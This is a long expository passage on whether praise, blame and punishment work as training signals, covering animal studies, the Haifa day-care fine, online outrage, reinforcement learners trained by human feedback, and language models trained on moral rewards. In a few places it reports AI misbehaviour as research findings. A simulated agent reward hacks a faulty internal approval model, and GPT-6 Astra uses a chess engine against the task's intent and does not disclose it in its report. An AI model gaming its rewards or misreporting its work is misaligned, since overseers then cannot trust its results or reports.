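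In a second study, females could feed behind a clear or an opaque barrier. At first they preferred the opaque one when the male was in view, but later the preference reversed. Males had punished females more for feeding behind the opaque barrier, perhaps because the females' behavior afterwards revealed that they had fed.

### Why biologists find so little punishment

Clutton-Brock and Parker count an attack on a cheat as punishment only if the cheat then behaves better. Biologists know of few species that punish in this sense. *Punishment and cooperation in nature* (Raihani, Alex Thornton and Bshary, 2012) reviews the subject, and *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) still lists only a handful of examples. Besides the cleaners and their clients, these include vervet monkeys. Male vervets punish females that start fights with other groups, and females punish males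 that stay out of the fighting. More recently, researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University described a fish that physically punishes its offspring to make them help (*Fishy parenting?*, Asia Research News).

This rarity is partly due to the definition used. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) counts any negative response from the victim of a violation, even showing displeasure or leaving, and finds that such responses seem common in many species. For example, chimpanzees punish those who steal from them, but researchers have not been able to get them to punish thefts from others.

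Animals may also have less need to punish. An animal that drives a thief off its food gets the food back at once, so it gains even if the thief learns nothing. And some biologists doubt that animals cheat much, because uncooperative animals usually have lower fitness than cooperative ones anyway.

These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. But the strict definition of punishment weakens the animal cases as evidence for the training-signal account. If an attack counts as punishment only when the target's behavior improves, every documented case is a success by definition. The list of species shows that this kind of training can evolve, but it leaves out attacks on cheats that taught them nothing.

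Raihani and Bshary think that researchers have neglected another function of punishment, competition. Suppose an animal loses 1 by attacking a rival and the rival loses 3. If they compete for the same mates or territory, the attacker may benefit even if the rival goes on cheating. That would fit the male cleaners' harshness toward large females, though it doesn't explain why the females then eat more flake. Raihani and Bshary also point out that people outside the laboratory often decline to punish, and may instead stop helping the offender or avoid him.

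### A fine that increased lateness

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a 20-week experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract did not mention any penalty for this. From week 5 to week 16, six randomly selected centers fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. The six centers then dropped the fine without explanation.

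The weekly counts give these average numbers of late pickups per center:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the toy example, a scolding that was too mild failed to stop the hoarding but did not make it more attractive. In the day-care case, the fine doubled lateness, which did not fall when the fine ended.

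Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, parents inferred from the fine how severely the manager would punish lateness. Suppose picking up his child half an hour late is worth 15 shekels to a father, but he thinks that each late pickup carries a 1 in 50 chance that the manager will expel the child, which would be as bad for him as losing 1,000 shekels. His expected loss is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. Then he reads the notice about the fine and concludes that the manager fines parents for lateness but doesn't expel their children. Being late now costs him only 10 shekels, so he comes late. When the fine ends, he still has no reason to fear expulsion, so being late costs him nothing.

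In the second explanation, the fine changed how parents saw lateness. They had seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous, and felt that they should not take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they wanted without guilt. The notice on the board looked very much like the offer of a deal, whereas a father who scolds his daughter for hoarding is not offering her one.

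Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that their data cannot rule out either explanation. The information explanation is a little simpler because it also covers the weeks after the fine was removed. The price explanation covers those weeks only if we also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity after its price drops to zero.

The timing also slightly favors the information explanation. Average late pickups rose from 6.5 in the first week of the fine to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 in the next three, as though parents were gradually testing what the centers would do. On the other side, Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment in which students answering 50 IQ-test questions did worse when they earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer than when they heard nothing about payment by results. Merely mentioning a price can therefore change how people see a task.

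Parents may also have learned from the opening of the notice that some parents had been coming late. A parent who learns that the teacher will have to stay for somebody else's child anyway has less reason to hurry.

Because the fine was assigned to centers at random, the study is good evidence that the fine caused the increase in lateness. It is much weaker evidence about why, since nobody measured what the parents believed. It also tested only one small fine, at ten centers in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* adapts the study to surveys in which people recruited online respond to a description of the situation. Such surveys make it easy to vary the conditions, but the respondents have no child to collect, so their answers are a poor guide to how often real parents would be late.

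### Likes and shares for outrage

People who judge others also get feedback. Someone who condemns a politician on Twitter (now X) soon sees how many others liked or shared the post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked whether this approval leads people to express more outrage later.

They first trained a program to recognize outrage, using 26,000 hand-labeled tweets. A tweet counted as outraged if its writer responded to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone, held them responsible or wanted to punish them. The program's labels matched the human labels 75 percent of the time. That is only moderately good, since labeling every tweet as not outraged would have been right about 56 percent of the time. But the program's labels agreed with those of expert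 raters about as well as the experts' labels agreed with one another.

The researchers then applied the program to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. When users' outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares one day, they posted 2 to 3 percent more outraged tweets the next day they tweeted.

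Part of the pattern resembles the update rule from the toy example, in which a learner responds to the difference between actual and expected reward. Users expressed more outrage after getting more approval than in the previous week. Results were inconsistent when users got less approval than usual, perhaps because people notice likes more easily than their absence. The effect was also smaller for users with a longer history on the platform, who may already have learned what their followers approve of.

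These data cannot show that the likes caused the outrage. If a scandal lasts two days, outraged tweets about it may get many likes on the first day and be common on the second, even if nobody learns from the likes. The researchers adjusted for earlier outrage and other feedback, and the result also held when they accounted for events on particular days. But a scandal that angers only some users could still produce part of the effect.

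Two experiments with 120 people each provide better evidence about cause. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network and then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to share. They could earn a bonus for collecting likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets brought more likes, and participants chose them more often over time, even if they had started in a network where everyone was calm. In the second, participants in the calm network got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to share those.

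Participants also learned by watching. Those who had seen mostly outraged tweets favored an outraged one on their first choice, before receiving any likes, and the likes then changed their behavior less. Twitter users in more ideologically extreme networks likewise expressed more outrage and responded less to likes. They may have learned from those around them, or outraged people may have chosen to follow extreme accounts.

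The experiments show that approval can change which judgments people share, but the researchers told participants to learn what the network liked and paid them for doing so. Neither kind of study measured whether anyone became angrier or came to think worse of the act. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, still describes the brain mechanism that would connect social media engagement to reward as hypothetical.

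### What an audience rewards

A father who scolds his quarreling children may learn from the result if they stop. Someone who condemns an airline online seldom finds out whether the airline has changed, but can count the likes within minutes. Suppose she expects 5 likes for either a measured comment or a furious one, and the furious one gets 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, she now expects 7.5 likes for a furious comment, and 8.75 after a second one gets 10. She will keep writing furious comments whether or not the airline treats its passengers any better.

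Audiences seem to reward strong language. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) cites earlier work in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20 percent. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. This would be expected if people want credit for condemning others, but those who feel most strongly may also be the most willing to give their names.

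Offline, too, people see those who punish on others' behalf as trustworthy and treat them better as a result, according to *Both Loved and Feared*. Jordan and colleagues thought this benefit could explain such punishment. It gives people who judge an offender a reason to care about looking principled, which may or may not lead them to the response that would do the offender most good.

An audience can also make the total punishment excessive. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a few strong condemners online may attract others until the punishment exceeds any useful level. If a thousand people each write one angry sentence, each may think it a mild rebuke, but the target receives all thousand. Readers may also overestimate how angry the writers are. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote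 a message, and found that observers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. Someone who learns from such messages how angry to sound could then learn to sound angrier than the writers felt.

This complicates the premise that judges gain when the other person's conduct changes, because an audience can reward them even if it doesn't. Punishment can stabilize almost any rule, and here too the result depends on what the group happens to approve of. But *Morality in the anthropocene* (2024) suggests that punishment by bystanders may have developed in small groups, where it deterred cheating. When the Mbuti shamed Cephu over his net, each critic wanted approval from people who would hunt with Cephu the next day. Those people had a reason to approve of criticism that changed his behavior, unlike most of the strangers who like an angry post.

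## Experiments with reinforcement learners trained by approval and sanctions

Researchers have to infer whether a person treats praise as a reward or as information. A programmer building an artificial learner has to choose one or the other, and can then observe the effects. Such experiments can show which lessons each kind of learner would learn, keep or lose, but not which kind people are.

### Three programs with human trainers

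The early experiments used live trainers. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that joined LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in virtual rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and it also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker feedback.

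Cobot treated all of this feedback as reward to maximize. It learned a separate policy from each user and then mixed the policies according to who was in the room, partly to keep a few enthusiastic trainers from deciding its behavior for everyone.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. It learned to do what users wanted if they had clear preferences. Its average reward still fell, but Isbell and colleagues did not take this as a sign that users were less satisfied. Some had become bored with actions they used to like, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. If a learner counts silence as a reward of zero, it gradually loses what it learned once satisfied users stop responding, as the praised child did.

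Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, tried a different interpretation. In Knox and Stone, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the aim is to let people teach a program without any expertise in programming. As Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) describe it, TAMER works in three steps:

1. It assigns each piece of feedback to the events just before it, since people take a moment to respond.
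2. From these examples it builds a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer will respond to action a in situation s.
3. It uses the model to choose an action, normally the one with the highest predicted feedback.

TAMER does not add up future praise, because an attentive trainer has presumably already considered each action's long-term effects. A TAMER dog whose owner rewards each step toward the house therefore goes inside and avoids the positive reward cycles that trapped the reward-maximizing dogs.

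In the game Tetris, TAMER cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game. Knox and Stone reported in 2008 that it learned about ten times faster than the best programs at the time that learned without a trainer. The comparison concerns how quickly the programs learned, not how well they eventually played.

TAMER's model assumes that the same act in the same situation will keep earning about the same feedback. Suppose an owner gives her dog a score of 1 for each of its first five correct turns, but only 0.2 for each of the next five because she now expects them. The model then predicts the average, 0.6, for a correct turn. If a slightly worse turn once earned 0.7, the model predicts more praise for the worse turn.

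MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They found that people's feedback depends on what the learner is currently doing. People judged the same middling performance by a virtual dog more favorably if the dog had been worse before than if it had been better. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore interprets feedback as a comment on how much better an act is than the learner's usual behavior in that situation. This quantity is called the *advantage*:

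A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) is how good the act is by the trainer's standards if the learner then behaves as usual, and the sum is the average of that value over all the acts the learner might have chosen.

Suppose the father values sharing at 4 and hoarding at 1, and his daughter shares with probability p. The average value of her choices is 1 + 3p, so the advantage of sharing is 3(1 − p) and the advantage of hoarding is −3p.

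| How often she shares | Feedback for sharing | Feedback for hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| 50% | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +0.3 | −2.7 |

A father who gives feedback like this hardly praises a child who nearly always shares, and he criticizes her rare lapses much more harshly than the daily hoarding of a child he expects to hoard. COACH updates its policy with a policy-gradient method, using the trainer's feedback in place of reward. When the feedback falls to zero, the policy stops changing, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback without undoing the training.

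MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach several behaviors to a physical robot. When trained with TAMER, the same robot tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones. But COACH works well only to the extent that people's feedback matches the advantage, which it does imperfectly. In the garden experiments, some people rewarded a dog even for walking the wrong way along the path. According to the advantage formula, they should have punished it, because a step away from the house is worse than what a half-trained dog usually does.

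### Approval after the judge has left

A COACH learner keeps what it learned after the praise stops only if no other incentive favors different behavior. The girl who hoards toys always has a reason to go back to hoarding. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a small simulated environment with a similar temptation and tested whether a learner could internalize its caregiver's approval.

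The world was a grid of 25 squares with a green square, three obstacles and an agent that could turn or move forward. Each move forward reduced the agent's reward by 0.045, and nothing in the world itself was rewarding. While a caregiver was present, the agent received a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, so a trip of four moves gave a total of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. After the caregiver left, the same trip gave −0.18, and the agent did better by turning on the spot.

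An ordinary reinforcement learner came to perform the task almost optimally while the caregiver was present. After the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, the learner soon stopped reaching the green square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second learner an *internalized social reward model*. This is a neural network that learns, from the caregiver's feedback, to predict how much approval each action would earn. The agent's total reward is

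U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

where R_e is what the world itself gives, R_s is the caregiver's feedback, R_i is the feedback that the network predicts, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the agent could also have kept its behavior by ceasing to learn. To address this, the researchers ran a second test in which they trained agents with a caregiver in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. After the move, some agents stopped learning, some learned from the internal model in place of the caregiver, and some kept learning from the caregiver's real feedback. Agents with the internal model behaved in ways that would have earned significantly more reward from the caregiver than agents that had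 stopped learning. They did not differ significantly from those with real feedback, although a test with ten runs could easily miss a modest difference.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right, while the internal model judges only one move at a time. A learner can therefore predict what its caregiver would approve of in a new place before it can do it there. But extra obstacles change only the route, and the green square looks the same in every grid, whereas a child who has learned not to hoard toys also has to recognize that taking all the biscuits is a similar act.

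When the researchers trained the internal model, which serves as the agent's conscience, on a twelfth of the data, the agent began reward hacking. It found loops of moves that the faulty model scored highly, so it earned more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. More feedback made the model much more accurate but took more of the caregiver's time. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more piece of feedback would improve its model too little to justify the time needed to give it.

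In their last experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached a goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way first. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left only if it had the internal model. The researchers note that a human caregiver would more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. Their agent would then learn to treat moving boulders as good in itself, because it cannot distinguish praise for a means from praise for an end.

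This is an example of what Ho and colleagues call a reward update, and it fits Sripada's argument that the basis for acquired tastes is fixed in advance. The agent values green squares because its designers wrote a formula that replaces real approval with predicted approval, not because it chose to. They also included nothing to correct the model after the caregiver left, so the agent would keep a bad lesson just as it would a good one.

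### Praise and blame from other agents

In a group, each member can be both judge and learner. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) simulated 100 agents on an island with no food. Each day they crossed bridges to look for food, and on one crossing in ten an agent fell into the water. Agents could ask one another where the food was, call for rescue or beg for a meal. An agent's response to these requests depended on three traits (honesty, courage and generosity), each a number between −1 and 1 that changed with experience.

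The populations differed in what counted as a reward. Selfish agents were rewarded for ignoring others' calls for help. A second type was rewarded by praise and penalized by blame, and these agents praised one another for honesty, rescues and gifts. A third type had a mix of selfish and selfless rewards, and a comparison group did not learn. In some runs, agents could also copy the traits of another agent that had done better by the same standard. The table gives the average number of deaths per day over 1,000 days, converted from Stenseke's scaled figures.

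| What agents found rewarding | Deaths per day | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 12.3 | not tested |
| Their own interest | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise, and avoiding blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless rewards | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Praise and blame clearly did better than selfishness, but only slightly better than no learning. Results without learning varied so much between the ten runs that this small advantage could be due to chance.

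Stenseke attributes the disappointing result partly to recklessness, and the rules of the rescue show why. The current has a strength s between −1 and 1, and a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. If it fails, both agents die. An attempt therefore leads to

2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s

deaths on average, while ignoring the call leads to one. Trying saves lives only when s is below zero. If every strength of current is equally likely, agents who always try lose one life per accident on average, exactly as many as agents who never try. Agents who try only when s is negative lose 0.75. A group that praises every rescue can thus train its members to be brave without saving anybody from drowning.

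The agents learned the behavior that others praised, as the training-signal account assumes, but the others praised the wrong behavior. The simulation could not correct this because the program fixed which behavior earned praise. The judges also lost nothing by judging.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) let the standard of approval develop among the agents. Each agent could see every sanction in the group and used these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts behavior into approved and disapproved. Agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever their own classifier marked as disapproved. In one simulated world, agents planted berries of different colors. The berries ripened faster if most of the field was one color, but the agents had different favorites.

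If a slight majority of agents in such a group happens to punish planting blue berries, the others learn that the group disapproves of blue and begin to punish it too. The experiments showed that shared norms can emerge this way and, under some conditions, make the group better off.

The mechanism does not favor useful norms over useless ones. The agents resemble the population in Boyd and Richerson's model, where punishment can stabilize cooperation or any other behavior. Because the motive to punish with the group was built in, the experiment shows what that motive could do once agents have it, but does not address the second-order free-rider problem.

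### Blame for what the agent caused

Stenseke's agents blamed one another for ignoring a call for help. In many situations it is harder to say what an agent should be blamed for, because other causes also contribute to the outcome. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, describes a camper in a dry forest. A safe campsite is worth 10 to him. An unsafe one is easier to reach and worth 20, but his campfire there will burn the forest down, which counts as −100. A pyromaniac will also burn the forest down, whichever site the camper chooses.

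The camper's total reward is −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he doesn't, so an ordinary reinforcement learner learned to set the forest on fire. A larger penalty for the fire would not help, because he receives it either way. Punishing a boy for windows that the wind breaks fails for the same reason.

Herlau's program penalizes the agent only for fires it is to blame for. It first checks whether the agent's act was an *actual cause* of the fire. The everyday test, whether the fire would have happened without the act, gives the wrong answer because the pyromaniac would have burned the forest anyway. Herlau uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, which allows one to hold other causes fixed. If the pyromaniac had stayed at home, the forest would have burned only if the camper chose the unsafe site, so the camper's choice counts as a cause.

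The pyromaniac's act is a cause too, so the program must also work out which causes the agent controls. It compares how soon an event will happen, given what the agent does, with how long the agent could have put it off:

blame = 1 − T(chosen act) / T(longest delay)

If an unsafe campfire happens within one step when the agent chooses it, but the agent could have delayed it for twenty steps, the blame is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If nothing the agent does makes the arson happen sooner, the two times are equal and the blame is 0. Herlau uses times rather than probabilities because the forest can burn only once. An agent that burns it down first "prevents" the arson, so probabilities would make the pyromaniac appear to be under the agent's control.

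In the experiment, the program estimated blame of 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the arson. Blame reduced the agent's net reward for the unsafe site to 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, while the safe site's was almost 10, so the agent camped safely. When its actions failed to take effect 30 percent of the time, the blame estimate for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.741, still more than enough to deter the agent from camping there.

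The blameless policy saves no trees, because the forest burns regardless. Blaming the camper benefits the person who blames him only if he keeps following that policy in forests without a pyromaniac. Herlau calls this notion of blame rudimentary and leaves intention for later work. A person also had to draw the causal diagram in advance, which determined what could count as a cause.

### A judge that gives reasons

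All the learners described so far receive judgments as numbers, so they can still choose a wrong act if its reward outweighs the penalty. The fine at the Haifa day-care centers may have worked similarly, by letting parents pay to come late. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed a learner that receives a duty and a reason instead. Dargasz (2025) built and tested it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

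The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may push someone off the bridge if it walks into them, and someone else may fall into the water and drown. A *moral judge*, which in the tests was a simple program, watches and stays silent unless the agent violates a duty. The judge then names the duty and the fact that gives rise to it.

Suppose an agent delivering a package already has the rule "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them", and it waits for the bridge to clear while somebody drowns. The judge responds with "rescue" and "someone is in the water". The agent adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the old one, so it rescues first whenever the two conflict. A filter blocks any action that would break the duty not to push unless a higher duty overrides it, so delivering the package can't outweigh a duty, however valuable the package is. A separate network takes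 over when there is someone to rescue.

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained only on numerical rewards, using a published method to calculate how much weight the moral rewards needed. The weight was 0.53 if the agent always began in the same place, but 3.56 if it could begin anywhere, because an agent one step from delivering its package needs a much stronger incentive to turn back. Each agent then completed 1,000 test episodes.

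| | Agent given reasons | Agent given numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a completed rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent given reasons pushed people only when its two duties conflicted, as the judge had taught it. The agent given numbers learned that it could let the person on the bridge pass and still reach the swimmer in time. It also learned where people fell in, and waited there. The agent given reasons often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell.

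The numerical approach did better on these figures. Dargasz replies that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat, so putting rescue first was reasonable, and that a rule of this kind does not depend on the timing in one small simulated environment. That is fair, but rigid rankings also have drawbacks. In another test, every episode began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision pushed the person into the water half the time. When a swimmer had a 10 percent chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed a rescue in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456. At 30 percent, rescues fell to 413, while pushes barely changed, at 450. The agent still put rescue first because it had not been given any reason that depended on the chance of drowning.

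Reasons also taught the agent only what its duties were. It learned how to carry them out from numerical rewards that Dargasz wrote by hand. The judge counted even stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the network had learned only to avoid actually pushing someone. When the judge objected, the agent ignored the complaint because it already had the relevant rule. The judge couldn't go on to explain what it meant, as a father could if his daughter protested that she hadn't pushed anyone.

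In another test, a motionless person blocked the shorter of two bridges. An agent that had learned its route before the filter was switched on kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered none of its 1,000 packages. An agent that had learned its route with the filter on took the other bridge and delivered all of its packages. Prohibiting a behavior after it has become a habit can therefore stop it without teaching the agent an alternative.

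### What the programmers supplied

In Dargasz's world, the program labels each situation with the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water". Stenseke's agents never have to decide whether a situation calls for courage or generosity, because each kind of request is tied to one trait. People have to learn these classifications, and they often disagree about them. A girl who keeps a toy from a rough playmate may not think she is hoarding. If her father thinks she is, a clear signal about hoarding will not resolve their disagreement.

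Unlike people, the simulated judges don't get tired, lose their tempers or fear retaliation, and in most of these worlds they have nothing to gain from better behavior. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether feedback can change a learner, but almost none on why anyone would give it. The learners also cannot hide what they have done, argue with the judges or resent them. Stenseke adds that his measure of success, the death rate, is visible only to someone outside the simulation, so a real community might not know which kinds of praise were saving lives.

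Cobot, the oldest of these programs, had more of these difficulties than its successors because the people who judged it were busy with their own activities. They changed their minds, and a few of them did much of the training. Some rewarded or punished Cobot for a reply that was not among the actions it was learning about, and it applied the feedback to the last action it had taken unprompted. A program that trains on a record of human ratings, as large language models do, can avoid this mistake, but only because someone has already matched each rating to the output being rated.

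## Experiments with language models trained on moral feedback

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Billions of numbers, called *weights*, determine these predictions. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text, including many passages in which people praise and blame one another. The model can therefore often predict whether people would approve of an act before anyone has rated its answers. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of what it writes.

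### From ratings to weights

A common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score r.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method changes the weights so that answers with high scores become more likely.

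In step 2, training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than another, raters should prefer that answer 73 percent of the time, rising to 88 percent for a 2-point gap. Like the internal model that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave their agent, the reward model predicts approval when nobody is there to give it. Developers can also use another language model instead of a person to rate the answers.

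The reward model makes mistakes, especially about answers unlike any that people have compared, and training tends to exploit them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the model as it was before. If β is the strength of this penalty and π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, the training aims for

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose someone asks about a medicine that the model has no information about. At first the model makes up an answer 80 percent of the time and replies "I don't know" 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores "I don't know" 2 points higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of that reply by e² ≈ 7.4, from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model gives it 65 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, the model gives it 93 percent of the time.

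A biscuit multiplied an action-signaling dog's odds by the same factor of 7.4. So the formula fits both a learner that collects reward under a penalty for changing and one that treats reward as evidence. We can't tell from the formula which of these a language model resembles or, as Turner argued, whether the trained model aims at reward at all.

A language model's weights don't change in ordinary use after training, so the absence of praise can't undo what it learned. The girl who shared her toys for praise, by contrast, went back to hoarding them because she kept learning after her father stopped praising her.

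### Blame typed into a conversation

For the same reason, a user who types "that was a disgraceful answer" does not change the model's weights. The complaint becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. The model may apologize and do better, since both the texts it was first trained on and the ratings used in later training favor replies that address a complaint. But a new conversation starts without that text, and the model is as likely as before to give the same answer. The complaint can have a lasting effect if the developer later trains on the conversation, or if the software saves a note about it and inserts that note into later prompts.

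Many users have thought that threats or bribes make a model perform better, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has made the same claim about threats. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on difficult academic questions in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. According to Search Engine Journal, one prompt threatened to report the model to human resources, another threatened to kick a puppy, and another told the model that its mother had cancer and offered it a billion dollars.

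None of this had a meaningful effect on overall performance. Wording could dramatically raise or lower the score on a single question, but there was no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help. In an earlier test, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness was similarly unpredictable, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting.

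This is good evidence against the popular practice of threatening models to get better answers, but it is weaker evidence about blame. Exam questions mostly measure what a model can do, and incentives don't help when the ability is missing. Smart's Tommy was too stupid to do his homework, and offering him a billion dollars would not have changed that. A threat also comes before the act, whereas blame responds to something the model has already done. And a threat such as "I will kick a puppy" contains no information about the correct answer.

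Words in a prompt can have a large effect when they contain information. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess and told it that the game would measure its ability against the best chess programs. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew the other, and never disclosed the engine in its final report. Hoang wondered whether a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what you can work out by your own thinking. Astra then used the engine in none of 5 games.

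Five games is a small sample, but a change from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is unlikely to be luck. The definition worked without any reward or threat, and without any change to the weights. The result doesn't clearly show that Astra had misunderstood the first prompt, because the definition also served as an instruction not to use the engine. Either way, a complaint such as "I wanted your own moves" could have the same effect for the rest of a conversation.

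### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Moral feedback has a lasting effect on a model only if it is used in training. Ratings can be used for this, but a rater's choice between two answers doesn't reveal which value the rater applied. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) instead expresses the values as formulas and uses them as rewards.

Their language model, which had about two billion weights, played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in the table are illustrative.

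| The model | The other player | Payoff to the model | Payoff to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 |

In a single round, a selfish player earns more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The *utilitarian* reward is the total for both players, so cooperating always earns more (6 instead of 4, or 4 instead of 2). The *deontological* reward ignores payoffs and enforces a duty by penalizing the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise, it is zero.

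If the penalty is 3 and the model also receives its own payoff, the combined reward favors *tit for tat*, which means copying the other player's last move. After the other player has cooperated, defecting brings 4 − 3 = 1 if they cooperate again and 1 − 3 = −2 if they defect, which is worse than the 3 or 0 from cooperating. After the other player has defected, the penalty does not apply, so defecting is better. The duty therefore protects only players who cooperated on their last move, which makes it closer to ordinary ideas of fairness than a rule of always cooperating.

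Tennant and colleagues found that the model could learn moral strategies from these rewards. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could also unlearn this when they switched to a moral reward. Their task was easier than the father's, since the girl still enjoyed the toys while he scolded her. The researchers changed the reward function, so selfish play no longer earned the same reward.

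Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games. But these also had two players, two moves and a table of payoffs, so they were a weak test of whether the model had learned anything general about how to treat others. *Pedagogical Games*, a newer study, trained a model only on numerical games with no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments about quite different subjects. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 percent.

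However, the reduction occurred after training on public goods games, in which everyone shares what the members contribute, but not after training on two-player games of reciprocity. The game's complexity also had to suit the model's ability. Perhaps a model can master a two-player game by learning a narrow rule about its opponent's last move, while a public goods game rewards something closer to concern for a group. Whatever the reason, training a model with a reward that counts as moral in one game does not necessarily make it behave morally in other settings.

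### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the act

A model can cooperate for bad reasons, like the agent that leaves the cheese alone only because people shout. A reward for the act alone is the same whether the reasons are good or bad, so one response is to reward the reasons. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) aims to train a model to apply a chosen moral framework to situations it has never seen. In testing, the only general instruction the model gets is that it is a helpful assistant, so any moral framework has to come from its weights.

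Arth Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared rewards for reasoning with rewards for acts. The two rewards were

R = R_env + 0.5 · R_action

R = R_env + 0.5 · R_reasoning

where R_env is the payoff from the prisoner's dilemma and R_action is a deontological reward like the one just described. R_reasoning comes from a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads the reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4. The judge considers whether the reasoning fits a duty-based framework, how good it is, whether it supports the move the model made, and whether the model seems to be gaming the score.

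Singh trained three models, each against an opponent that played tit for tat: two from Google's Gemma 2 family (27 and 9 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Some copies received only the payoff, others also received one of the two moral rewards, and an untrained copy served for comparison.

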